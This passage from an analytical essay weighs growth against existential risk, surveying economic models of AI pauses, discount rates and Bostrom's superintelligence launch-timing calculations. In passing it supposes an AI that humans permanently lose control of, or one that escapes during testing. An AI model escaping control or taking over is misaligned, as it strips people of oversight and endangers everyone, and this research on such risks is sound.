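The probability of long-run survival is positive only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. If β is no greater than α, people cannot keep reducing the hazard without also reducing their consumption towards zero. In an earlier paper on the same idea, Aschenbrenner likewise warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew strongly with the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but so slowly that its total over time is still infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level because people still want more consumption badly enough to keep running the risk.

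Macroeconomists' estimates of γ are mostly above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in a simulation that begins in 1949, when nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. They set the present hazard at 0.1 per cent a year and choose the other parameters so that the hazard starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is then about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small, though it matters if the future is vast, and a one-off risk of just over 1 per cent from the leap itself would cancel it.

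The simulated society also makes very large sacrifices, putting more and more of what it could consume into safety. With its parameters, technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent, so the share of potential consumption that people actually consume halves about every 58 years. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort because it omits output lost to regulation, but even a hundred times as much would be a tiny share of the world economy.

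Wealth lowers the hazard only if governments turn it into protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current spending on existential safety is far too low even for a government that discounts the future at conventional rates. In a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that pressure to race can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. This objection is weaker in a coordinated world, so coordination strengthens one part of the argument for growth.

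*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes an effect that works against the wealth effect. A higher chance of extinction makes people more impatient, because no one may be left to benefit from their investments. Parents can prepare for their own deaths by providing for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. A greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to pay for preventing it, even in a society rich enough to do so.

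### How much risk growth is worth

γ also determines how much danger a society should accept for more growth. The economist Charles Jones has built two models of this choice. In his 2016 model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, developing technology is like playing Russian roulette because each proportional advance carries the same chance of catastrophe. If γ is above 1, people should advance to a certain level and then stop, because by then they are rich enough that more consumption isn't worth the risk.

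In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies similar reasoning to an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long society should run it depends heavily on γ. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, the risk is 1 per cent a year, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of growth is worth the risk until they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen about 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, and the accumulated chance is about 4 per cent.

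Growiec and Prettner (2025) find the same divide in *The Economics of p(doom)*. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little existential risk, however fast the economy would grow. But Jones found that even then, people should accept much more risk if the AI would also lengthen their lives, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, may not lose value as people get richer.

Jones and *Existential Risk and Growth* agree that richer people should want more safety, but they draw nearly opposite lessons about growth. The main reason is that in Jones's models people are safe once they stop. If the world already contains nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, stopping leaves those dangers in place. The models also differ in what people can do with their time. Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma'*, lets society pause the AI while safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden reported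 that the code had mistakenly searched only for nearby solutions. The corrected version found cases where some pause was best.

### When speed itself is dangerous

In the Russian roulette model, speed makes no difference to the total risk. Ten experiments that each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world carry a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, whether people run them in one year or fifty. People can lower that risk only by running fewer experiments.

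Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this by making the yearly transition risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The Russian roulette model is the case where ζ is 1. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. This could happen if experiments interact, or if regulators who can check one new technology properly can't check four at once. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total risk.

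Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which persuades people to spend more on safety that year. When society adjusts its spending this way, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, this threshold is 5, compared with 1 when safety spending doesn't adjust, provided that safety spending can still keep up with the danger.

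This result depends heavily on the kind of safety people can buy. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so running experiments at the same time makes protection cheaper. But this saves nothing on protective equipment, because each laboratory needs its own. The formula treats all safety spending like wastewater monitoring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this overstates the advantage of speed, and they expect that in other plausible models faster progress would raise transition risk.

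The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) looks for the growth rate that minimizes total risk. It concludes that this rate is typically positive and may be high, and that below that rate people do not have to choose between consumption and survival. This result is more useful than a general preference for speed because it recognizes that growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

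Suppose the present state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the transition risk is 0.4 per cent a year, and ζ is 2. At half the present speed, the transition risk falls to 0.1 per cent a year, which reduces the total yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The same progress takes twice as long, but humanity still runs a fifth less risk overall. At a tenth of the present speed, it runs about twice as much risk as it does now, because it is exposed to the state risk for so long. The best speed in this example is half the present one, where the two yearly risks are equal. If the present transition risk were 0.025 per cent a year instead, the best speed would be twice the present one.

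2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper and concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The quoted passage supports only the weaker claim that the safest speed is above zero if there is any state risk. In the example, slowing down is safer whenever the present transition risk is greater than the present state risk. Whether that is true today is a factual question that can't be settled with these models.

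### Safety that takes time

The case for speed weakens further if some kinds of safety don't improve faster when technology does. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If it grows like 1 + *t* raised to the power 1.5, it outpaces the institutions and knowledge that would have made it safe, so the total hazard is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving.

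This explains how the first calculation could support waiting 46 years when Trammell and Aschenbrenner recommend speed. In that calculation, safety research continues while the machine's launch is delayed, so each year of delay makes a safe launch more likely. In their main model, safety research speeds up or slows down with everything else. If a treaty stops the launch but also closes the laboratories that would have made it safe, the delegates still face the background hazard, and waiting no longer makes the launch safer.

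It is unclear how much safety knowledge needs calendar time to develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents evidence that scientists quickly turn their attention to a technological danger once it becomes obvious. If so, faster science would bring protection sooner and lower the risk of extinction, unless it made an entirely new and more dangerous kind of technology too likely. The paper concludes that faster science probably does good on balance, but that there is a real chance it does harm.

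Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish between learning by doing, which comes from building and using more of a technology, and learning by waiting, which comes with time. Some side effects appear only after years, however many people use the product, while others appear only once a great many people use it, when it may be impossible to withdraw. In their model, a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives is the best safeguard against a developer whose interests and private knowledge are uncertain. They add that time also lets people reduce the harms, which they suggest may be harder once a technology has spread widely. If so, a short wait at small scale could achieve more than a longer one later.

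Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the timing of AI development at a company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. The company faces state risk from operating its current AI and transition risk from building a better one. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if that month's research would remove more future risk than the company would incur by running its current model for the month. This extends the first calculation's rule from one launch to a series of dangerous steps.

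Gan takes the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, which supposes that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of humans permanently losing control. At the start, pausing is very valuable because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the risk lies ahead. If the company does its usual amount of safety research, a month's pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous and little time remains for new safety knowledge to help. If the company instead pauses for a year at the very beginning and moves the computing power it was using to build stronger models to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent.

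Many forecasters would put the original chance of catastrophe much lower than 75 per cent. In Gan's model, a lower figure reduces the danger of waiting and the danger ahead in the same proportion, so the best time to pause stays the same. A more important assumption is that safety research on early models will protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive as research on the first, the best time to begin the year's pause moves to about month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, rather than the 30 per cent it would be if the company paused at the start. With only one of these changes, starting the pause later barely helps. But the loss of knowledge alone raises the chance of catastrophe after a year's pause from 15 per cent to about 31 per cent.

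## How discounting the future changes the answer

The calculations so far have given a year of human life the same weight whether it falls in 2030 or 2530. Governments usually discount instead, giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $103 next year and $1,922 a century from now are both worth $100 today. Two delegates who agreed about every risk could still disagree about a forty-year wait if they discounted at different rates.

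### The Ramsey rule

Economists often work out the rate with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg.

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (written γ in the growth models) is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1 and people get 2 per cent richer each year, an extra dollar does about 2 per cent less good for each year it is delayed.

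The other term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later. A planner with a δ of 1 per cent would let two people suffer a century from now to spare one person the same suffering today, even if all three were equally rich and equally certain to exist.

The British government adds a term for catastrophic risk to its discount rate. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, breaks the government's present rate of 3.5 per cent into 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth and 1 per cent for catastrophe.

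Because growth makes later dollars less useful but doesn't make later lives less valuable, the British government leaves the growth term out when it discounts health, and uses a rate of 1.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom would abolish this special rate, but they suggest letting the money value of health rise by about 2 per cent a year, which has nearly the same effect.

The chance that a civilization won't survive is a good reason to give later benefits less weight, since nobody may be there to enjoy them. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting well-being on this ground, to allow for events that a planner's model leaves out. But the delegates already include a background hazard in their calculations, so they would count the same danger twice if they also put it in the discount rate. Ord prefers to treat survival separately in any case, because the danger can vary over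 time and people's choices can change it.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. The review set δ at 0.1 per cent, solely to allow for the possibility of extinction. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, this gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent.

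Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that nearly all the urgency came from the low δ. In his own climate model, δ started at 3 per cent and fell to about 1 per cent over 300 years, because he wanted the model to match observed interest rates and saving. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term discount rate at 4.5 per cent. To prevent $1 million of damage a century from now, it is worth spending $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

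Nordhaus then ran his model with different values to see which assumptions mattered. The prices below are what people should have paid in 2005 to emit a ton of carbon under each set of assumptions.

| | δ | η | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's review | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |
| Nordhaus's model | 3%, falling | 1 | $17 |
| Nordhaus's model with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| The same with a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

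Nordhaus, using his own parameter values, recommended cutting emissions by 6 per cent at first and by 25 per cent in 2100. With Stern's δ, the same model gave a cut of 50 per cent by 2015. But the last row shows that a planner can care equally about every generation and still see little urgency. The present generation has little reason to make sacrifices for later people if they will be much richer and extra money matters much less to the rich.

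This reasoning fails for the dangers that most concern the delegates. A catastrophe could leave later people poorer than we are or prevent them from existing, and in either case growth would be no reason to neglect them. Freeman and Groom make a similar allowance for public projects that help most when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparation. They recommend discounting the benefits of these projects at 1.5 per cent for the first thirty years, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary projects.

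According to the Cato Institute, the official US estimate of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide fell to $7 or less under Trump's first administration and rose to $190 under Biden's, and much of the change came from the discount rate.

Specialists agree more than this suggests. Drupp and colleagues conducted a survey, mostly in 2014, of economists who had published on discounting. The rates they recommended for long-term public projects ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent and a mean of 2.3 per cent. More than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. They disagreed more about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean 1.1 per cent and the highest 8 per cent.

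Most of the economists did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Applying it to each economist's own values for δ, η and *g* would have given 3.5 per cent on average, well above the rates they recommended. Many commented that the rule leaves out uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods, and these economists tended to recommend lower rates.

Freeman and Groom's new survey also supports a discount rate of about 2 per cent for risk-free benefits. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues compared economists with philosophers and summarised the result in their paper's title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

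### Why the rate should fall over time

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) doubted Stern's very low discount rate but thought economists knew much less about the right rate than they supposed. He had already shown that this uncertainty itself matters. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that a planner who doesn't know the right rate should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves.

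Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent forever. The table shows what $1 million at various dates is worth today.

| Years from now | At 1% | At 5% | Average | Single rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $607,000 | $756,000 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $368,000 | $6,700 | $187,000 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6,700 | less than 1 cent | $3,400 | 1.1% |

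The average of the two rates is 3 per cent, and over ten years the planner should use a rate close to that. Over 500 years, the 5 per cent scenario adds almost nothing to the average present value, so the planner should use a rate close to 1 per cent. At a constant 3 per cent, the $1 million would be worth about 30 cents, roughly 11,000 times too little.

The argument requires the uncertainty to last. If high and low rates eventually drifted back to a common average, the discount rate would not keep falling indefinitely. The argument also depends on converting future amounts into today's money. If the planner instead averages what a dollar invested today would grow to, the high rate dominates and the planner's rate rises over time. After a century, the dollar would grow to $2.72 at 1 per cent or $148 at 5 per cent, and the average of these corresponds to a rate of 4.3 per cent. Weitzman (2009),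 in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, adds a growth model in which people are poor when returns are low. A dollar then matters more to them, which gives the low-rate scenarios extra weight and strengthens the case for a falling rate.

In Britain, HM Treasury discounts at 3.5 per cent a year for the first thirty years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Freeman and Groom recommend 3 per cent and 2.5 per cent for the first two periods, then 2.25 per cent from year 76 to year 125. After year 125, they would stop using a standard rate and have officials examine directly how a project affects people's welfare.

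### Should later well-being count for less?

None of this justifies giving people's well-being less weight just because they live later. Ramsey called that practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a 1992 essay that planners should deal directly with each of the usual reasons for discounting. If a benefit may never arrive, the planner should multiply it by its probability. If later people will be richer, the planner should count extra money as less useful to them. Neither reason makes an injury that is certain to happen to a later person less important. Parfit compared pure time preference, as this practice is known, to caring less about the effects of our actions by some percentage for each yard of distance.

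In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen thinks the best defence of a positive δ appeals to special obligations. People may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps a generation may put itself and its children before people in the distant future. Mogensen suggests that moral philosophers have agreed on a δ of zero partly because they overlooked such reasons.

Parfit objected that special ties may allow us to give our children more benefits, but don't allow us to inflict grave harm on strangers. He also argued that concern for strangers should level off at some point instead of shrinking for ever. With δ at 1 per cent, a person living 1,000 years from now counts 1/145 as much as one living 500 years from now, though both are equally strangers to us. A treaty that allowed the release of a dangerous machine would harm people as well as withhold benefits from them,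 so Parfit's first objection applies to much of what the delegates are deciding.

Another defence of pure time preference is that without it, people today would have to give up too much for the future. In Weitzman's growth model, people who don't discount well-being should save a share of their income equal to 1/η, which is half if η is 2. If capital earns 6 per cent, a pure time preference (δ) of 3 per cent reduces this to a quarter. Nordhaus imagines scientists discovering that a quirk of the climate would cost 0.01 per cent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On the Stern review's assumptions, it would be worth making a single payment today of about 15 per cent of the world's yearly consumption, or $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus also worries that governments with such low discount rates might start wars over dangers they imagined centuries ahead.

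Parfit and Cowen replied that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly. A generation could refuse to give up more than, say, a tenth of its income and still count a later death as equal to an earlier one. Pure time preference would let it neglect later people even when protecting them required almost no sacrifice. This reply seems logically right to me, but the delegates must still decide where to set the limit.

 

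The mathematical objection to not discounting is that if humanity lasts for ever, a future worth 1 every year and a future worth 2 every year both add up to infinity, so a planner who compares only totals can't prefer the better one. The economist Tjalling Koopmans therefore suggested that planners have to discount even without an ethical reason, although he said he preferred neutrality between generations. Ord replies that discounting fails too if value can grow faster than the discount rate. He avoids the problem by considering only futures that end, however late. The problem is real for theories about infinite futures, but it gives no reason to choose a discount rate of 3 per cent over a rate of a millionth of 1 per cent.

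### What discounting does to the pace

Suppose buried waste will kill a million people 500 years from now. With δ at 0.1 per cent, as in Stern's review, those deaths count the same as about 607,000 deaths today. With δ at a constant 3 per cent, they count for less than half of one death. At that rate, even the deaths of eight billion people would count for only about 3,000.

The effect on the delegates' launch date is nearly as large. In their earlier example, the background hazard *h* was 0.1 per cent a year, the launch risk began at 20 per cent, and research reduced it at a rate *k* of 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that a successful launch would make life twice as good for ever. Each year of waiting then costs a year of the better life, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

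(*h* + δ/2) / (*h* + δ + *k*).

| δ | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 39 years |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 23 years |
| 1% | 9.8% | 14 years |
| 3% | 19.8% | 3 months |

If δ is 3 per cent, an endless future is worth only about 33 times as much as its first year, so the delegates have little to lose from a catastrophe and launch almost at once. The median economist surveyed by Drupp and colleagues, whose δ is 0.5 per cent, would wait half as long as someone who doesn't discount well-being at all.

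Discounting favours speed here because the machine is ready and its benefits would begin immediately, but it favours slowness when the benefits are remote. Suppose a research programme lowers well-being by one unit now and raises it by ten units in 200 years. Those ten units are worth 8.2 today if δ is 0.1 per cent, but only 0.03 if δ is 3 per cent, so a planner using the higher rate would cancel the programme. Discounting also reduces the weight given to distant disasters that technology could prevent, such as asteroid impacts, as much as the weight given to those it could cause.

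The Ramsey rule shows the same effect on the whole economy. If the return on capital, *r*, is fixed, people choose how much to save, and consumption grows at (*r* − δ)/η. With a return of 5 per cent and η at 2, consumption grows by 2.45 per cent a year if δ is 0.1 per cent, and doubles in about 28 years. If δ is 3 per cent, it grows by 1 per cent a year and doubles in about 70 years. A more impatient society would switch on a finished machine sooner but might take much longer to build it.

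### Market rates without a rival

Nordhaus wants discount rates to match market returns because capital is productive. If ordinary investments earn 5 per cent, a project that earns 1 per cent may leave later generations worse off than if the money had been invested elsewhere. This argument is strong when the choice is between a sea wall and a railway. It is much weaker for existential risk, because investment returns can't compensate people for extinction.

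Market interest rates also reflect conditions that a coordinated world need not build into its discount rate. People who will live centuries from now can't lend or borrow today. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* adds that environmental damage and other market failures distort interest rates, and recommends a δ of zero. Racing pressure could distort them further, because part of what a company earns by being first is business its rival loses. Investors count this as a return, but the world as a whole gains nothing from it.

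For the next few decades, at least in Britain, it may make little difference whether the discount rate comes from the Ramsey rule or from bond yields. Freeman and Groom calculate a risk-free rate of 1.875 per cent from the Ramsey rule, with an allowance for rare disasters, and inflation-linked British government bonds yielded about 2 per cent in June 2026. But the bond yields they list extend only forty years ahead, and no market sets a price for safety in 2500.

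The delegates' decision would also change the discount rate itself. If the economy doubled every year, as it roughly does in *AI 2040*, and η were 1, a dollar next year would be worth only half as much as a dollar today, even without pure time preference. If growth stopped, the growth term would disappear and only δ would remain. The delegates can't use today's interest rate to choose a pace, because that rate depends partly on the pace investors already expect.

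## The interests of people alive now

A delegate who gives later well-being full weight may still want to launch early to save people who would otherwise die before the launch. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during the forty-year wait that one delegate proposes, and a machine that cured most diseases would have saved many of them. This argument for speed doesn't depend on distant galaxies or on people not yet born.

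### Living long enough to benefit

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom also asked what a utilitarian should do on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Hardly anyone in the distant future meets that condition, because a decision large enough to affect them also changes who meets whom and which children are born. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people now living, by about 40 years each on average. Bostrom thought this loss was comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

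The answer changes if some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settlement of space. Bostrom argued that technological forecasts have been too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. He admitted that vast wealth might add little to well-being, since Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people with far less. But extra years of healthy life and greater mental powers may not lose value in the same way. If they don't, even a 1 per cent chance of living for billions of years would be worth a great deal. People could lose that chance through extinction, or by dying of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who cares about the living therefore has to balance these two dangers, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed.

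### The surgery comparison

In 2026 Bostrom built a series of models of this balance. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. The patient might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something if nothing changes.

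The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

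(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below

1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. The limit depends much more on the cure for ageing. If the machine raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life were also twice as good.

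### How long the living should wait

People shouldn't accept a 97 per cent risk if they could reduce it first. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the launch risk each year, as in the earlier rule for choosing a launch date. But the danger of waiting is now the chance that an individual dies of any cause, rather than the chance that humanity dies out. Bostrom sets this chance at 2.5 per cent a year, 25 times the background hazard in the delegates' example.

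If the delegates launch their machine today, it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year. Waiting a year would therefore lower the risk by about one percentage point. That adds 14 years to the average person's expected life (1 per cent of 1,400), and the year of waiting adds about one more, for a total gain of 15 years. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of another 1,400 years, which is an average loss of 28 years across everyone. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the delegates should launch at once.

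In Bostrom's model, the best plan for delegates who cared only about humanity's survival was to wait 46 years, until the risk was 2 per cent. About two-thirds of the people now alive would be dead by then. The average person today could expect to live about 460 more years under that plan, compared with 1,120 if the delegates launched immediately.

If research reduces the risk at rate *k*, the best time for people now alive to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). For the delegates, that risk is about 32 per cent. Bostrom gives the following waits for other cases.

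| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | never |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which critics have called arbitrary, would barely change when the delegates should launch. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the delegates should launch at a risk of 33 per cent instead of 32. But if the machine added only 20 years to the average life, they should wait about 12 years, until the risk had fallen to 11 per cent.

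The death rate is a weaker point in the model. Sixty-two million deaths a year is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, less than a third of the rate Bostrom uses. His constant rate gives the right average for remaining years of life, but it overstates how many people will die soon. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At the actual rate, the delegates would lose about 9 years of expected life by waiting a year and gain 15, so they should not launch at once. The loss from waiting grows as today's population ages, so the best wait is probably a few years.

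### Discounting, better lives and caution

Pure time preference makes a very long life less attractive. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

In the earlier case, the delegates launched sooner when they discounted future well-being, because the machine improved life immediately. If the machine only makes life longer, discounting leads them to launch later, because the extra years come last. The table shows how several assumptions change how long it is best to wait when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

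| Assumptions | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The better life after the launch would be, the sooner people should launch, but only up to a point. With 3 per cent discounting and the same rate of research, they should wait until the risk is below 34 per cent, however good that life would be. Above that level, a year of research raises their chance of reaching that life by more than death and discounting reduce its value.

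The last row reflects that people usually value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which doubling the length of a life makes it worth about 1.67 times as much. This implies only mild caution, since someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a doubled life and a 40 per cent chance of immediate death. The estimate also covers only how people value their own lives, so we can't infer from it how they would weigh a risk of everyone dying together.

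### The old and the young

These averages combine people whose interests conflict. Suppose the machine's risk today is 50 per cent and research reduces it at 5 per cent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch at once, and would at any risk up to 66 per cent. Someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk is 24 per cent, by which time the first person would probably be dead. The delegates' ages could therefore affect their decision. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), warns that it is rational for people who value their own survival to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

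Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the people who are worst off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because the difference in age is too small to make up for their shorter lives.

Some people think the young have the stronger claim, because the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom considers one version, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, the best wait before launch would be much longer, because the main benefit, a much longer life, would lose most of its value, and a failed launch would deprive the young of years that the old have already had.

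Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which the machine would cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but much weaker evidence about how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

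Family ties soften the conflict. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He also sees a danger that the launch could be delayed endlessly, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to expect several more decades, each group may leave it to its successors. Competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greater in a coordinated world, where an international body might have wide discretion over the date.

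### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far research has reduced the risk by the same proportion every year. Bostrom thinks the risk will fall faster once the machine exists, because researchers can then examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about the first four months after the machine is ready, then at 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

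If a machine's risk starts at 50 per cent, a 16-month pause would reduce it to 26 per cent. Another five years would reduce it only to 20 per cent, while people went on dying at the usual rate. Assuming 3 per cent discounting, lives twice as good after the launch and some risk aversion, the best pause is therefore about 16 months. It is also about 16 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, but a little over six years if it starts at 80 per cent.

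The machine might instead be five years away, with safety research reducing the risk by only 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent and people can build the machine sooner, the best strategy in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 16 months and then launch. The launch then comes nearly four years before the machine would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80 per cent, the launch should come about two years after the machine would have been ready.

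This strategy is easier for a coordinated world to follow, because nobody can overtake it during the pause. But it depends on how much safety research can be done only on the finished machine. In Gan's model, a company did best to pause at the very beginning, as long as what it learned from early AI models would still protect it from later ones. Bostrom's model also assumes that all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch. If the machine might escape during testing, people would have less reason to hurry to build it.

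Another version of the model partly supports the delegate who wanted conditions instead of a date. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is when it is finished. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers test it each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and a machine with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Testing makes people better off in both scenarios, because they launch a promising machine sooner and hold back a bad one for longer.

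### If medicine improves first

People have much less reason to hurry if they are no longer dying of old age. Bostrom considers a world in which ordinary medicine reduces the death rate to 0.07 per cent a year just as the machine is ready. The table uses the scenario with the 16-month pause and shows how long people should then wait.

| Risk when the machine is ready | Deaths as now, 3% discounting | Deaths fall, 3% discounting | Deaths fall, 1.5% discounting |
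|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the wait lengthens less, because impatience for a better life has replaced death as the main reason not to wait. At a lower rate, people are willing to wait for decades if the machine is very dangerous.

Bostrom calculates that if people were confident that an expected treatment would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, waiting fifty years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. He also considers the possibility that nearly finished AI makes the world more dangerous. Doubling the death rate shortens the longest pause in the table's first column from just over six years to about two and a half.

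In an online discussion of the paper, critics complained that Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely such a medical advance is, although it could change his answer by decades. They also pointed to brain preservation, which might let people who die during the wait be revived later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer, but said that longevity research had been slow and that very few people choose to have their brains or bodies preserved. This gives the delegates a good reason to fund medical research, including research with narrower and safer AI, while the machine stays off. The deaths of 170,000 people a day are a reason to pursue whatever would save them soonest at an acceptable risk, whether or not that is superintelligence.

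### Adding up lives, and asking permission

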